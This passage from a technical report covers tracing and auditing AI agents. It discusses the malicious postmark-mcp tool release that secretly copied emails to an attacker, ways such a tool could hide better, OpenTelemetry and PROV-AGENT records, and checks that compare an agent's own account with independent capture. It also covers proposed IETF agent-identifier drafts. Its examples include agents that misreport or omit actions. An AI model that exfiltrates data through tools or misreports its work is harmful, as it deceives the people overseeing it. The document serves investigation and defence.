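Namespaces protect against impersonation, and would have helped only users who checked the prefix. They don't help when a publisher's later release is malicious, since it would come from the same verified account. The registry also leaves security scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces that reuse its data. Publishers can't currently delete a server's entry, and this restriction would have preserved some evidence here, but the registry's maintainers can remove malicious entries from public view.

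*ETDI*, a proposal summarised in *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), would go further. Publishers would sign each tool's definition, and any change in function would need a new signature and fresh approval from users. A signature proves who published something, so the publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the bad release as easily as the good ones. The request for fresh approval might have stopped some users, but only if the publisher had declared the change.

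The other, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that manages MCP servers, lists it as open on 1 May 2026, and the July specification doesn't include it. The next version is due on 30 March 2027. A hash that covered only the tool's definition would not have detected the added line. If the server computed the hash, clients would also be relying on the server they were trying to check.

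### From a bad release to every run that used it

When a tool turns out to be malicious, a company has to find the runs that called the malicious release. Here it would start from an advisory such as Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), published on 26 September. Consider a hypothetical company, with invented figures, that runs agents on six machines and keeps good records.

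1. **From the advisory to the machines.** The package name and release number link the advisory to each machine's installation record. Three machines have 1.0.18, two have 1.0.15 and one doesn't have the package. The investigator confirms the three with the package hash and notes when each of them installed and removed it.
2. **From the machines to the server.** Each machine's configuration gives the server a label, such as "mail". The machine's ID and this label together identify the server in the logs. If the configuration doesn't fix a release, a restart may install a newer one, so the log needs the release number at every start.
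3. **From the server to the calls.** The investigator searches the three machines' records for calls to "mail" while the bad release was installed, and finds 260. Of these, 205 called sendEmail. The other 55 called tools that don't have the extra line in 1.0.18, so the investigator sets them aside.
4. **From the calls to the runs.** Each call's record contains its trace number. The 205 calls belong to 140 runs, and the traces give the agent, the model version and the user for each one.
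5. **From the runs to the emails.** The message ID in the tool's result matches an entry in Postmark's own log of sent mail, which should list every recipient, including the hidden one. The company can then read what leaked and change any passwords in it.
6. **Back from the emails to the runs.** The investigator searches Postmark's log for the outside address and finds 212 emails. Seven have message IDs that appear in no trace. They probably came from a machine that the company didn't know about, such as a developer's laptop.

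Koi warns that developers often install such servers without telling their security teams, so the servers don't appear in any inventory. The last search matters because the first five steps can find only machines already on the company's list.

Losing any one identifier would hamper a different step of the investigation. Without release numbers, the investigator would have to suspect every email sent since 17 September from all five machines with the package, including the two that never had a bad release. Without trace numbers, the company would know which emails had leaked but not which agent had sent them or for whom. Without message IDs, the investigator could still match emails by recipient, subject and time, but this would be unreliable if an agent sent the same reminder twice in a minute.

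Koi's report came eight days after the first bad release, so even a company that deleted its traces after 30 days could have run the whole search. If the discovery had taken two months, that company would have already deleted its traces of the earliest calls, and Postmark's log would have been the only record of them, if Postmark had kept it that long.

The attacker was also fairly careless, which made the search easier. The tool returned genuine message IDs and sent the hidden copies through the customer's own Postmark account, which left a record outside the attacker's control. A tampered tool could return false IDs, or send the copy straight to the attacker's computer instead of through Postmark. The sent-mail log would then look normal, and the company would have to search its network records for connections to an unfamiliar address.

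## OpenTelemetry and PROV-AGENT: joining records of models, orchestrators and tools

The company that had installed postmark-mcp could trace a leaked email to the agent that sent it because each call's record contained a trace number. OpenTelemetry, the project that defines common formats for traces, has fields for the models, agents and tools involved in each step, but it requires few of these fields and by default omits the model's inputs and outputs. PROV-AGENT, a research system from August 2025, records which data each step used and produced. That is closer to what an investigator needs, but the system has been demonstrated on only one workflow. Both rely on software to report its own activity.

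### Rebuilding a run from its spans

When the refund email arrives, the orchestrator generates a trace ID, such as 7f3a, and starts the top span. If the orchestrator calls another service, it adds the trace ID and its current span ID to the request. The other service copies the trace ID into its own spans and stores the caller's span ID as their parent.

No service needs to know the whole tree. Each one sends its finished spans to a collector, in any order, and a program later gathers the spans with the ID 7f3a and attaches each to its parent. A shortened version of the refund trace would look like this:

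| Span | Parent | Step | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | None | The whole refund case | Orchestrator |
| b2 | a1 | Call to the usual model, which timed out | Orchestrator |
| c3 | a1 | Search for the account notes | Orchestrator |
| d4 | a1 | Call to the fallback model | Orchestrator |
| e5 | a1 | Call to the payment tool | Orchestrator |
| f6 | e5 | Transfer of the money | Payment service |

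In *ExecWeave*, a paper on tracing agents, Wong and Chen (2026) credit the earlier system Dapper with showing that this method can reconstruct requests across large services with low overhead.

The search for the account notes and the call to the fallback model share a parent span, but the tree has no direct link between them, so an investigator has to find the connection in the contents of the spans.

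### OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI

OpenTelemetry set up a group for generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's existing fields described things like web requests and database queries, but not prompts or token counts. In the current format, the top span of a run is usually called "invoke_agent", with a "chat" span beneath it for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call, as OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows.

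The table gives the requirement levels of the main fields in April 2026, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Where it appears | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, such as "chat" | All spans | Required |
| Provider | Model and agent spans | Required |
| Agent ID, name and version | Agent spans | Required if they exist |
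| Requested model | Model and agent spans | Required if available |
| Conversation ID | Model and agent spans | Required if available |
| Responding model | Model and agent spans | Recommended |
| Response ID | Model and agent spans | Recommended |
| Tool name | Tool spans | Recommended |
| Tool-call ID | Tool spans | Recommended if available |
| Instructions, messages, tool inputs and results | Spans of the matching kind | Only if someone turns them on |

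These levels aren't final. OpenTelemetry labelled the fields "Development" and has since moved them to a separate repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* dates to 5 May 2026. OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old page (*Moved*). On 21 August the new repository still had the Development label and no official release, according to TrueFoundry (2026), which sells software for running AI models. At least one detail had probably changed by then, because Greptime describes version 1.41 as requiring the tool's name in a tool span's title.

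The provider field has also been renamed from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", and the value for xAI has changed from "xai" to "x_ai", according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of fields. OpenTelemetry asked existing software not to switch to newer versions by default, so that updates wouldn't break dashboards without warning. As a result, one company's logs may contain both sets of names, and a search for xAI calls that uses only the new names would miss some. Storing the format version with each trace would help.

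### What the fields can identify

The generative-AI fields don't fully cover the four meanings of "refund-agent". The agent's name identifies its type. The version field identifies a release, but it is optional free text, such as "1.0.0", so it is reliable only if the team keeps it up to date. The conversation ID comes closest to identifying a running instance, and none of these fields identifies the owner.

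The provider field is a best guess by the instrumentation, the code that creates the spans. Many hosting companies offer interfaces that copy OpenAI's, so customers can reach them through OpenAI's software library. If the refund company calls a Llama model this way, its tracing code may record the provider as "openai". OpenTelemetry acknowledges that the field "may differ from the actual model provider" and suggests checking the model names and the server's address. Programs also use the field to determine which provider-specific details to expect, so calls to Claude on Amazon Bedrock should appear as "aws.bedrock", and a search for "anthropic" would miss them.

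OpenTelemetry has a stronger requirement to record the requested model than the responding model, although an investigator has more need to know which model responded, as the Codex and Fable 5 cases showed. The general fields also include no reason for a switch, so a trace could show that a customer requested Fable 5 and got an answer from Opus 4.8 without showing that a safety classifier caused the switch.

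A less obvious gap is that traces recorded with the default settings don't link tool calls to the model calls that requested them. When a model requests a tool, its provider gives the request an ID, which the tool's span should also contain. But the model's span contains the ID only in its output messages, which the software doesn't record by default. The tree doesn't show the connection either, because the model calls and tool calls are all children of the same agent span. An investigator therefore has to infer it from timing, which works if the agent does one thing at a time but is unreliable if it makes several model calls at once.

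In the refund case, the default trace would show that the usual model timed out, the fallback model answered and the payment tool reported no error, but it wouldn't contain the account number. It might identify the document collection the orchestrator searched, but not the page it found, because the list of retrieved documents is also optional.

The standard operations also cover only part of the refund's path. They include model calls, document searches, tool calls and agent runs, but not policy filters, formatters or human approvals. Of the nine participating entities, only the filter and the approver had authority to stop the payment. A developer can and should add spans for them under custom names, but another company's tools couldn't interpret those names.

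### How traces break

Even well-designed fields are no help if the span is missing. Five common causes leave different gaps:

| Cause | What the investigator finds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No trace for most runs | A disputed run seems never to have happened |
| A service drops the trace ID | Two separate trees | The tool call seems to have no caller |
| A component has no instrumentation | A step with nothing beneath it | The tool seems to have done all the work itself |
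| A retry | One long span, or several similar ones | Three attempts look like one, or one task looks like three |
| Expired logs | Spans without their contents | The step seems never to have had an input |

Sampling means keeping only a share of traces to save money. If a company keeps 10% at random, a customer's disputed refund has a one in ten chance of being among them. If two services each picked their own 10%, only 1% of refunds would have both halves, so services usually make one decision at the start and pass it along with the trace ID. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should fill in early because they can affect this decision. For a model call, they are the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port. The responding model can't be one of them because it isn't known until the answer arrives. A company could therefore keep every request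 for Fable 5, but to keep only the ones that Opus 4.8 answered, it would have to hold all the spans until the run ended and then decide.

Dropped identifiers affect MCP tools in particular. Wong and Chen note that an MCP client and server can each keep a good record of their own work, but nothing links the two records unless the call includes the trace ID.

Gaps in instrumentation depend partly on the product. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot exports full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is still in beta. A team that uses all three would have a full trace of Copilot's work but would have to piece together much of the rest.

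Software libraries often repeat a failed request automatically, and how these retries appear in a trace depends on what the tracing code wraps. If it wraps the whole operation, three attempts look like one slow call, and the trace may keep only the last response's ID. If it wraps each attempt, a reader may mistake three attempts to pay one customer for attempts to pay three different customers.

Parts of one trace can expire at different times. Some companies keep prompts in a separate store and put only a pointer in the span. If a company keeps spans for a year but deletes stored prompts after 30 days, a span from March will still point to its prompt in June, but the prompt will be gone.

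Even a system that rarely misses a step can leave many traces incomplete. If it records each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a complete trace is about 74% for a six-step run (0.95^6) and 36% for a 20-step run. For 95% of the six-step traces to be complete, the system would have to record each step about 99.1% of the time.

Real gaps usually aren't independent, and that changes the result a lot. If the 5% losses always hit whole runs, for example because the collector was down, 95% of traces would be complete. If they never hit the same run twice, only 70% would be. If one service has no instrumentation, no trace is complete, even if the other five of the six steps are always recorded. The average recording rate is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents a company could investigate.

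Companies may also struggle to measure how often spans go missing. If span e5 in the refund trace disappears, span f6 still contains e5's ID, so a reader can see that a span is missing. If f6 disappears, nothing in the remaining trace shows that it existed. The same is true of any span at the end of a branch, and these spans often record the steps that moved money or deleted files.

### PROV and PROV-AGENT

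W3C PROV, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium, is a standard for describing how people and programs produced a piece of data. It has three basic categories. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or generates entities, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. The term "agent" therefore covers the finance employee who clicked Approve as well as AI agents.

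In the refund case, the page of account notes would be an entity. The fallback model's call would be an activity that used the page and generated another entity, the payment request. This would record the link that the tree of spans left out.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C PROV standard to AI agents, adding specific types for an agent, a tool run, a model call, a prompt and a response. It records ordinary computing steps in the same graph, so an investigator can trace a mistake from a model's answer into a simulation and back.

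Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that builds an object layer by layer. After each layer, an AI agent helps to choose the settings for the next. The graph for the second layer would contain these links:

1. The sensor driver used the scientist's experiment set-up and generated the sensor data.
2. A physics model used the sensor data and generated several possible control results.
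3. An evaluation program used the control results and generated scores for them.
4. The agent's tool used the scores, the control results and the agent's decision for the first layer.
5. To help it choose, the tool called GPT-4o. That call used a prompt and generated a response.
6. The tool generated the decision for the second layer, which the graph attributes to the agent.

Souza and colleagues describe a query for tracing where an error came from and how far it spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent chose a control result with a score of 0.41 when another should have scored 0.78. An investigator would start at the decision and go back through the tool's run to the prompt. If the prompt contains both scores, GPT-4o probably made a bad choice. If the evaluation program generated 0.78 but the prompt doesn't contain it, the code that wrote the prompt dropped it. If the program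 never generated 0.78, the investigator would go further back, to the physics model and the sensors.

The same query also works forwards. The third decision used the second, the fourth used the third, and so on to the end of the print. For an object with 1,000 layers, the graph would flag all 998 later decisions. The error could have reached any of them, but most might have been the same without it, so the investigator still needs the change test to narrow the list. "Used" also means only that the software passed an input to a step, so the graph would show that the tool received the first layer's decision even if GPT-4o ignored it.

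Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They showed five queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, while the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the answers were right, how much recording slowed the workflow, or whether an investigator would do better with this graph than with an ordinary trace.

The program stores only the agent's ID and name, although the design allows for versions. Its model records contain the provider, the model name and settings such as randomness. The paper's code example requests "gpt-4o", an alias, so the record probably wouldn't identify the model snapshot used. Recording also depends on developers marking each tool in their code, and an unmarked tool would leave the same kind of gap as a missing span.

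### The agent's account and independent evidence

A trace or a provenance graph usually contains what the system's own software reported. This includes records from ordinary code, such as a line that logs each tool call, and the model's own description of what it did and why, either part of which can be wrong. In independent capture, a separate program that the agent doesn't control observes the work.

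In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Vispute and Kadam of Oracle propose keeping both. Their main example is an agent that investigates database failures. At each step, the agent records its intent, what it observed and what it concluded in a format called the Agent Execution Record. They argue for asking the agent because actions don't reveal reasons. One run might check a database's connections because they come next on a list, and another because the error message hinted at them. Both runs would make the same tool call and get the same result.

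Three programs then collect separate evidence. One copies every request and response that passes between the agent and its local MCP servers, another logs each shell command, and the third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but not edit them. After the run, a script compares them with the agent's account and looks for actions the agent left out or made up, and for inputs that don't match. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request contained "Ashburn".

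The script summarises the comparison as a fidelity score between 0 and 1, an average that could hide the most important mistake. If the refund agent made 20 tool calls and misreported only the account number in the payment, 95% of its inputs would still match. The paper doesn't list input matching as part of the score, so it is unclear whether the Montreal error would lower it. A list of mismatches would be more useful to an investigator. Vispute and Kadam have published a plan for measuring fidelity but no results yet, so nobody knows how often agents misreport their actions in this format.

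Wong and Chen's ExecWeave, from October 2026, compares the events that the agent's software reports with what the operating system shows, such as which programs started, which files changed and which network connections opened. They checked the documentation of five popular tracing products, including LangSmith and Langfuse, and found that none described making this comparison by default. AgentSight, an earlier research system for Linux, does make it.

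Matching the two records is the hard part. The agent's software might report that Agent A ran a command, while the operating system shows a numbered process with no agent's name. ExecWeave looks for matching processes within a short window, at most three seconds by default. It links the command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate, and labels the link as inferred. This rule is sensible because a wrong link could attribute one agent's action to another.

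The rule fails when the right process is missing from the record. ExecWeave's portable version checks for new processes at intervals and can miss short ones. Wong and Chen ran each combination below 30 times:

| How long the process lasted (median) | Time between checks | Times ExecWeave saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
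| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

Suppose Agent A calls a tool that takes two seconds and runs git for 16 milliseconds of that time. Agent B starts a longer git process during the same two seconds. If ExecWeave checks for running processes every 500 milliseconds, it will probably see only B's process and could link it to A's command, since there is no other candidate. In a test with artificial data, Wong and Chen removed the true process, left one similar one, and confirmed that ExecWeave can make this mistake. A simpler matching rule did equally well on their test cases, so they don't claim that their method is more accurate.

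ExecWeave also recorded all four model calls in one real run with AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and connected the agents to the right process. This shows that the parts work together, but only in one run on one Linux machine.

The two kinds of evidence are useful for different questions about the refund:

| Question | The agent's account | Independent capture |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it choose that account? | A stated reason, possibly false | No evidence |
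| Which account number did it send? | What the agent reports sending | The actual request, if it passed through the monitored channel |
| Did the payment tool start another program? | Only if the tool's result mentions it | Yes, if the tool ran locally and the program lasted long enough |
| What did the bank do with the request? | Only the bank's reply | Only the connection and the reply |

Independent capture would probably not have exposed postmark-mcp. The exchange between the agent and the tool looked normal, and operating-system records would have shown only the expected connection to Postmark. Someone would have had to read what the tool sent over that connection to find the extra address.

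Still, capturing the tool call is the best place to start for most companies. It records the exact input that led to the action, doesn't rely on matching processes by time, and covers the field the agent is most likely to need to explain. Monitoring the operating system makes more sense for coding agents, which can run almost any program.

### How much to record

OpenTelemetry recommends against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they may be sensitive and take up a lot of space. The alternatives are to record them in the spans or to keep them in a separate store with a pointer in each span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for live systems that handle sensitive data or a lot of data, partly because a company can then give different people access to the spans and the stored contents.

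Storage is the weaker of the two reasons for leaving content out, at least for something like a refund desk. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation takes up 25 to 130 KB in their format, or about 560 KB if the system saves a full snapshot of the agent's state after every step. These figures come from one simplified example, but even at 560 KB per refund, a company with 10,000 refunds a day would produce about 2 TB a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An agent that reads long documents or works for hours would produce far more. Unless someone marks records to keep, their software by default deletes them after 14 days, which is short for a customer complaint, or once there are more than 50.

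Privacy is harder, because a full refund trace contains the customer's email, account number and perhaps the details of a dispute. Vispute and Kadam allow companies to remove sensitive fields before keeping a record for longer, but here the account number is both the most sensitive field and the one that explains the error. In the benchmark tests described earlier, models could not locate a fault at all once the trace no longer contained the content of the decision.

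One compromise is to replace the account number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator could see that the number in the payment matched the one in the account notes without reading either. The key is needed because account numbers are short enough that someone could otherwise compute the code for every possible number and look up the match. This only works for exact values, so it wouldn't help if the problem was a misunderstood sentence in the email.

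Independent capture also slows tasks down. In Wong and Chen's tests, ExecWeave's portable version increased running time by 62% to 409%. The shortest task went from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds and the longest from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. These tasks mostly read and wrote files and started programs, which is the worst case for this kind of monitoring. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down much less, but nobody has measured that.

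The refund company could reasonably record the identifiers, versions and links for every run, since they take up little space and contain few secrets. For steps that move money, it could also keep the full inputs and outputs in a separate store that staff can open only for an investigation. It could capture the payment tool's requests independently. The company should keep the stored inputs and outputs at least as long as the spans that point to them, and longer than the period in which customers can complain.

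## Internet-Drafts for agent identifiers: one identity across organisations

A trace number sent with each request can connect the steps of one run, but it isn't enough when one company's agent calls another's. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. To claim a refund, the traveller has to show which of the three agents went wrong.

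Even if all three operators recorded the same trace number, each would hold only its own part of the log and could refuse to share it. They would also use different names for the same agent. The agency might record the traveller's agent as "client-7", while the traveller's software calls it "travel-assistant". By the time of the complaint, the airline might have updated, copied or deleted its agent. The trace number doesn't identify any of the agents or the people responsible for them. The first caller chooses the number, so it isn't evidence of who that caller was.

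Two sets of proposals from 2026 address this problem. Chris Hood of the company Nomotic wants every agent to have a permanent identifier that other companies can look up. Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT want each participant to keep records that an auditor can combine afterwards.

### The standing of the proposals

Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Submission does not imply endorsement, and a draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Hood published version 02 of *AGTP Identifier Chain* (2026) on 1 June. It expired on 3 December, and no version 03 seems to have appeared by 5 December. Kühlewind and Birkholz's second version is dated 7 September and expires on 11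 March 2027.

There is little sign of adoption. In August, the IETF's *References to draft-hood-agtp-identifiers* listed eleven documents that cited Hood's identifier draft, all from Hood's own series. Hood wrote in June, in the main draft of that series, *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (2026), that no production implementations existed. Its change notes mention "deployed implementations", which may be prototypes. Hood also reports that AGTP has a registered port number and address prefix, but registration only reserves them.

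In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a meeting to set up a working group on the subject. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), argued that existing logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but don't connect it across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. In August, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed another logging format, so companies now have several unofficial options.

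### One purchase through ten identifiers

AGTP is a proposed alternative to HTTP, the protocol behind the web, for traffic between agents. Suppose the restaurant-equipment company's stock agent asks its buying agent to reorder six ovens. The buying agent places the order with the sales agent of an invented manufacturer, Calder Ovens. Hood's ten identifiers would cover the order as follows:

| Group | Identifier | What it identifies here |
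|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Agent-ID | The buying agent or the sales agent |
| Persistent | Owner-ID | The company accountable for each agent |
| Context | Session-ID | The exchange in which the agents discuss prices and place the order |
| Context | Task-ID | The whole restocking job, including the delivery booking |
| Interaction | Request-ID | The order that the buying agent sent |
| Interaction | Response-ID | The sales agent's reply |
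| Interaction | Action-ID | The acceptance of the order |
| Governance | Evaluation-ID | Calder's check of the order against its rules |
| Governance | Decision-ID | The verdict of that check |
| Audit | Audit-ID | The signed record that contains the others |

The session and task identifiers are optional. The buying agent creates the Request-ID itself, because if the server created it, the agent couldn't prove that it had sent the request before the server received it. The governance platform, which checks what Calder's agents may do, then evaluates the order. The Evaluation-ID points to the inputs, the scores and the policy in force, and the Decision-ID points to a verdict such as "permit" or "deny" and the reasons for it. The two IDs are separate because one evaluation can produce several decisions, for example if the platform defers an order and approves it later.

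Calder's sales agent puts the identifiers in one record and signs it. The Audit-ID is a hash of the signed record. When the buying agent reports back to the stock agent, it signs its own record, which contains the sales agent's Agent-ID and Audit-ID and preferably the address where Calder keeps its records.

If 60 ovens arrive instead of six, an investigator can start from the buying agent's record and follow the link to Calder's, which contains only a hash of the order. If either company saved the order, the investigator can use the hash to check that the copy is genuine. If neither did, the investigator can tell from the records that the sales agent accepted an order, but not how many ovens it was for.

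Purchases also carry a fingerprint of the seller's published details, so Calder's server can refuse an order from an agent that checked the wrong seller or an outdated description. Hood recommends adding a signed statement of what the buyer's owner authorised. Such a statement would also help the traveller, if it had specified economy class.

Agents sign these records when they answer AGTP requests, so if an employee had started the buying agent from an ordinary web page, there might be no signed record of its side of the purchase. Calder's record also has no separate field for the ID of the agent that placed the order, which is an odd omission if the record is used to settle disputes between two companies.

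The drafts also conflict on the Owner-ID. Under the identifier draft, a server must refuse any request without one. Four weeks later, Hood wrote in the main draft that agents do not send the Owner-ID as a separate request header and that it belongs in the agent's identity document. A server that followed the identifier draft could therefore refuse every request from an agent that followed the main draft.

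### What the chain of records protects

Each record contains the Audit-ID of the agent's previous record. Suppose the oven order is record 41 in the sales agent's chain. If Calder later changes the time on record 41, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in record 42. Calder has the signing key, so it could sign new versions of record 41 and every later record. But the customer who received the original record 42 may still have it, and it contains the old hash of record 41.

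The chain is therefore better evidence when a busy agent's customers keep their records than when an agent deals with one customer. The newest record has no successor, so Calder could remove it without breaking the chain, and only the buyer's copy would prove it had existed. Hood does not put Audit-IDs in AGTP's public log, which covers events such as registration and retirement. Buyers should save every record they receive, since the seller's store may hold the only other copy.

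### Records that an auditor can join

Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on existing web standards instead of a new protocol. Each participant records its own behaviour and passes on a shared trace number, a reference to the previous event and the identity of whoever it is acting for. Their May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), has four kinds of record:

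- Interaction records contain what the user asked for or approved.
- Action records contain what an agent did, as seen at the service where it took effect.
- Delegation records contain the authority that one agent gave another, with its limits.
- Authorisation transition records contain changes in permission, such as a user allowing an agent to edit a calendar that it could previously only read.

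The interaction record for the flight would contain the request for a cheap fare. If the traveller's agent left out the price limit when it delegated the booking, that agent is probably at fault. If the limit reached the airline's agent, which booked business class anyway, the airline is at fault. AGTP could show that the three agents' records are genuine and linked, but the limit would be easier to find in a delegation record.

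The May version recommends a recorder that is independent of the agent. The September version adds a cheaper option in which each agent runs its own store and also sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the operators, but it gives each company a copy of the records if there is a dispute between them.

The shared details can also disappear partway. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal on a mailing list, asked how a delegation chain would stay intact if one step used cookies or access keys. If the booking agency logs in to the airline's website with a saved cookie, the airline may see only the agency's account and have no record of the traveller. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or all the operators collude.

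### When an agent stops being the same agent

AGTP computes the Agent-ID from an origin document, the Agent Genesis, that a governance platform issues when a company registers an agent. The document lists the agent's owner, type, environment and permitted actions. It can refer to a software package but has no field for the model or system prompt. The table applies Hood's rules to several changes.

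| Change to the buying agent | Agent-ID |
|---|---|
| New model | Same |
| New system prompt | Same |
| Second copy running under the same registration | Same for both |
| Memory copied into a newly registered agent | Same for the original, unrelated ID for the new agent |
| Move from testing to live use | New, because the origin document contains the environment |
| Sale to another company | New |

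A company could therefore replace the model and keep the Agent-ID, but would need a new ID to move unchanged software from testing to live use. This makes some sense if the ID is meant to establish who is responsible for an agent and what it may do, but it does not reliably show what ran. The signed records also have no field for the model or prompt version, so an investigator could prove that the buying agent ordered 60 ovens without learning which model it used.

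Two copies of the sales agent might also finish records at the same moment and link both to record 41. Hood treats a badly linked record as evidence of forgery or omission, so the agent would lose its top trust rating. To avoid this, an honest company would have to register each copy separately or make the copies take turns. Each record identifies the server, which would distinguish copies on different servers but not copies on the same one.

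Copying an agent's memory can pass on its errors without its history. Suppose the buying agent's notes wrongly list ovens as sold in packs of ten, and the company copies the notes into a new agent. The new agent could repeat the mistake under an ID with a clean record. Hood lets an owner name a successor when it plans to retire an agent, but copying memory doesn't retire the original agent. The new agent's record should therefore include the source of its memory and the date of the copy.

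Chan and colleagues' proposal avoids some of these difficulties by giving each chat session its own identifier, since a short session is unlikely to span a change of model. But a buying agent that works for months needs something to connect its sessions. Their comparison with aircraft is useful here. An airline can replace an engine without changing the tail number because the maintenance log records the new engine. Unlike an aircraft, however, an agent can be duplicated along with its log.

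In a February 2026 concept paper, mainly about agents inside companies, the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a task. It also asked whether identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations.

The main argument for a lasting identifier is that an agent's history and permissions stay with the agent. If the equipment company edits its buying agent's prompt every week and each edit creates a new identifier, Calder would have to approve the agent 52 times a year. It would probably end up approving each new identifier automatically, without any real check. An owner could also escape a bad record by changing one line of a prompt.

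The argument for giving an agent a new identifier each time it changes is that Calder approved the agent based on how it behaved, and a new model may behave differently. The postmark-mcp package kept its name when its publisher added the line that leaked emails. A separate version field would protect only companies that check it, whereas a new identifier would stop the agent until somebody approved it again.

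The best compromise seems to be to give each agent a lasting identifier and require a version code in every signed record. The code would be computed from the model's snapshot name, the prompt, the tools and the memory. If it had a separate part for each, Calder could accept a new prompt automatically but require fresh approval for a new model. A new identifier would be needed only when an agent changes owner or a copy of it starts to work independently.

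Hood's drafts only partly identify which version of an agent acted. The agent's public identity document has a recommended field for a hash of its software package, but the hash doesn't cover a model rented over the internet, and the document describes the agent's present state, not its state on the day of the order. Even the fuller version code would miss changes that a model provider makes without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did in August 2025.

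### Tracking people through their agents

Suppose someone uses one agent to deal with a pharmacy, a lawyer and an airline. If all three see the same Agent-ID, anyone who obtains their logs can combine them into a profile of that person. Hood acknowledges this risk and suggests pseudonyms for owners, or several Agent-IDs under separate Owner-IDs. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when the services don't need to match their records. *Agent Identity Architecture*, a draft from April 2026, aims to avoid global identifiers altogether.

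Separate identifiers work well for private individuals, because an investigator with legal authority could still ask the issuer to connect them. The issuer has to keep the list that connects them for as long as the services keep their logs. The trace number has to be separated in the same way, since one number in all three logs would connect them whatever the Agent-IDs were. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque code when a request leaves an organisation. The originating organisation would keep the key.

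Deleting personal data is harder because the Audit-ID is a hash of the whole signed record, so blanking any field changes the hash and invalidates the signature. Hood nonetheless suggests blanking the personal fields in old records while "preserving the chain". A company could store the old hash beside the blanked record, but nobody could then check that the two belonged together. It would be better to keep personal details outside the record from the start and include only a keyed code. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose something similar for conversations, where the public log would contain only a hash.

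### False and borrowed identifiers

An Agent-ID is public, so anyone can copy it into a request. To confirm that the ID belongs to the sender, a service has to check that the sender holds the matching secret key. Hood's companion draft ties the Agent-ID to the certificate securing the connection, and without that check the ID doesn't prove who sent the request. Hood also allows unsigned records during development, but other companies must treat them as unverified.

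Someone with a stolen key can forge records that pass the check. Hood's remedy is to revoke the agent, after which any later records are suspect and earlier ones "remain valid". Suppose a thief takes the sales agent's key on 1 March, and Calder notices and revokes the agent on 10 March. Under this rule, any records forged in those nine days would count as genuine. An investigator should instead treat records as doubtful from the earliest date the theft could have happened, and look for customers' copies.

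A valid identifier doesn't prove that an agent acted for its owner. Someone might trick a properly registered agent into placing an order. The order's signature would still be genuine, so an investigator would need to see the instructions the agent received to discover the trick.

### The power of the registry

An AGTP server must reject a request if it can't find an active registration for the Agent-ID in a registry it can reach. The platform that registers a company's agents could therefore cut the company off from every other AGTP user by suspending those agents, or by accident if the platform went offline. A revoked Agent-ID never becomes available again.

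*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has the platform sign the log of registrations and revocations so that an agent can't forge its own history. This also stops the agent's owner from correcting a false entry. Hood notes that the registration mechanism may be subject to the author's own pending patent applications, though the core protocol is meant to be royalty-free.

The usual replies are to have several registries, let each company choose which to trust, and publish a log so that outsiders can notice changes. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with more than one log. These measures make secret tampering harder, but they don't help a company whose registry openly and wrongly removes its agent. That company needs a right of appeal and a quick way to register elsewhere without losing the agent's history. AGTP would give the agent a new ID if a new platform issued a new origin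 document, so other companies would have to accept evidence linking the two IDs.

### Agents that carry no identifier

Anyone can download a model with public weights and run an agent that sends ordinary web requests with no identifier, or that controls a browser and looks like a person. No registration system can prevent this, but services could refuse unidentified agents where the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues considered identifiers most justified for uses such as financial transactions and contact with real people. Calder might let any agent read its catalogue but accept orders on credit only from registered ones.

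This would leave out some harmless agents, such as one a hobbyist runs at home, so registration would have to be cheap and open to individuals. It would also do little against criminals, who could use a stolen identity or avoid the services that ask for one.

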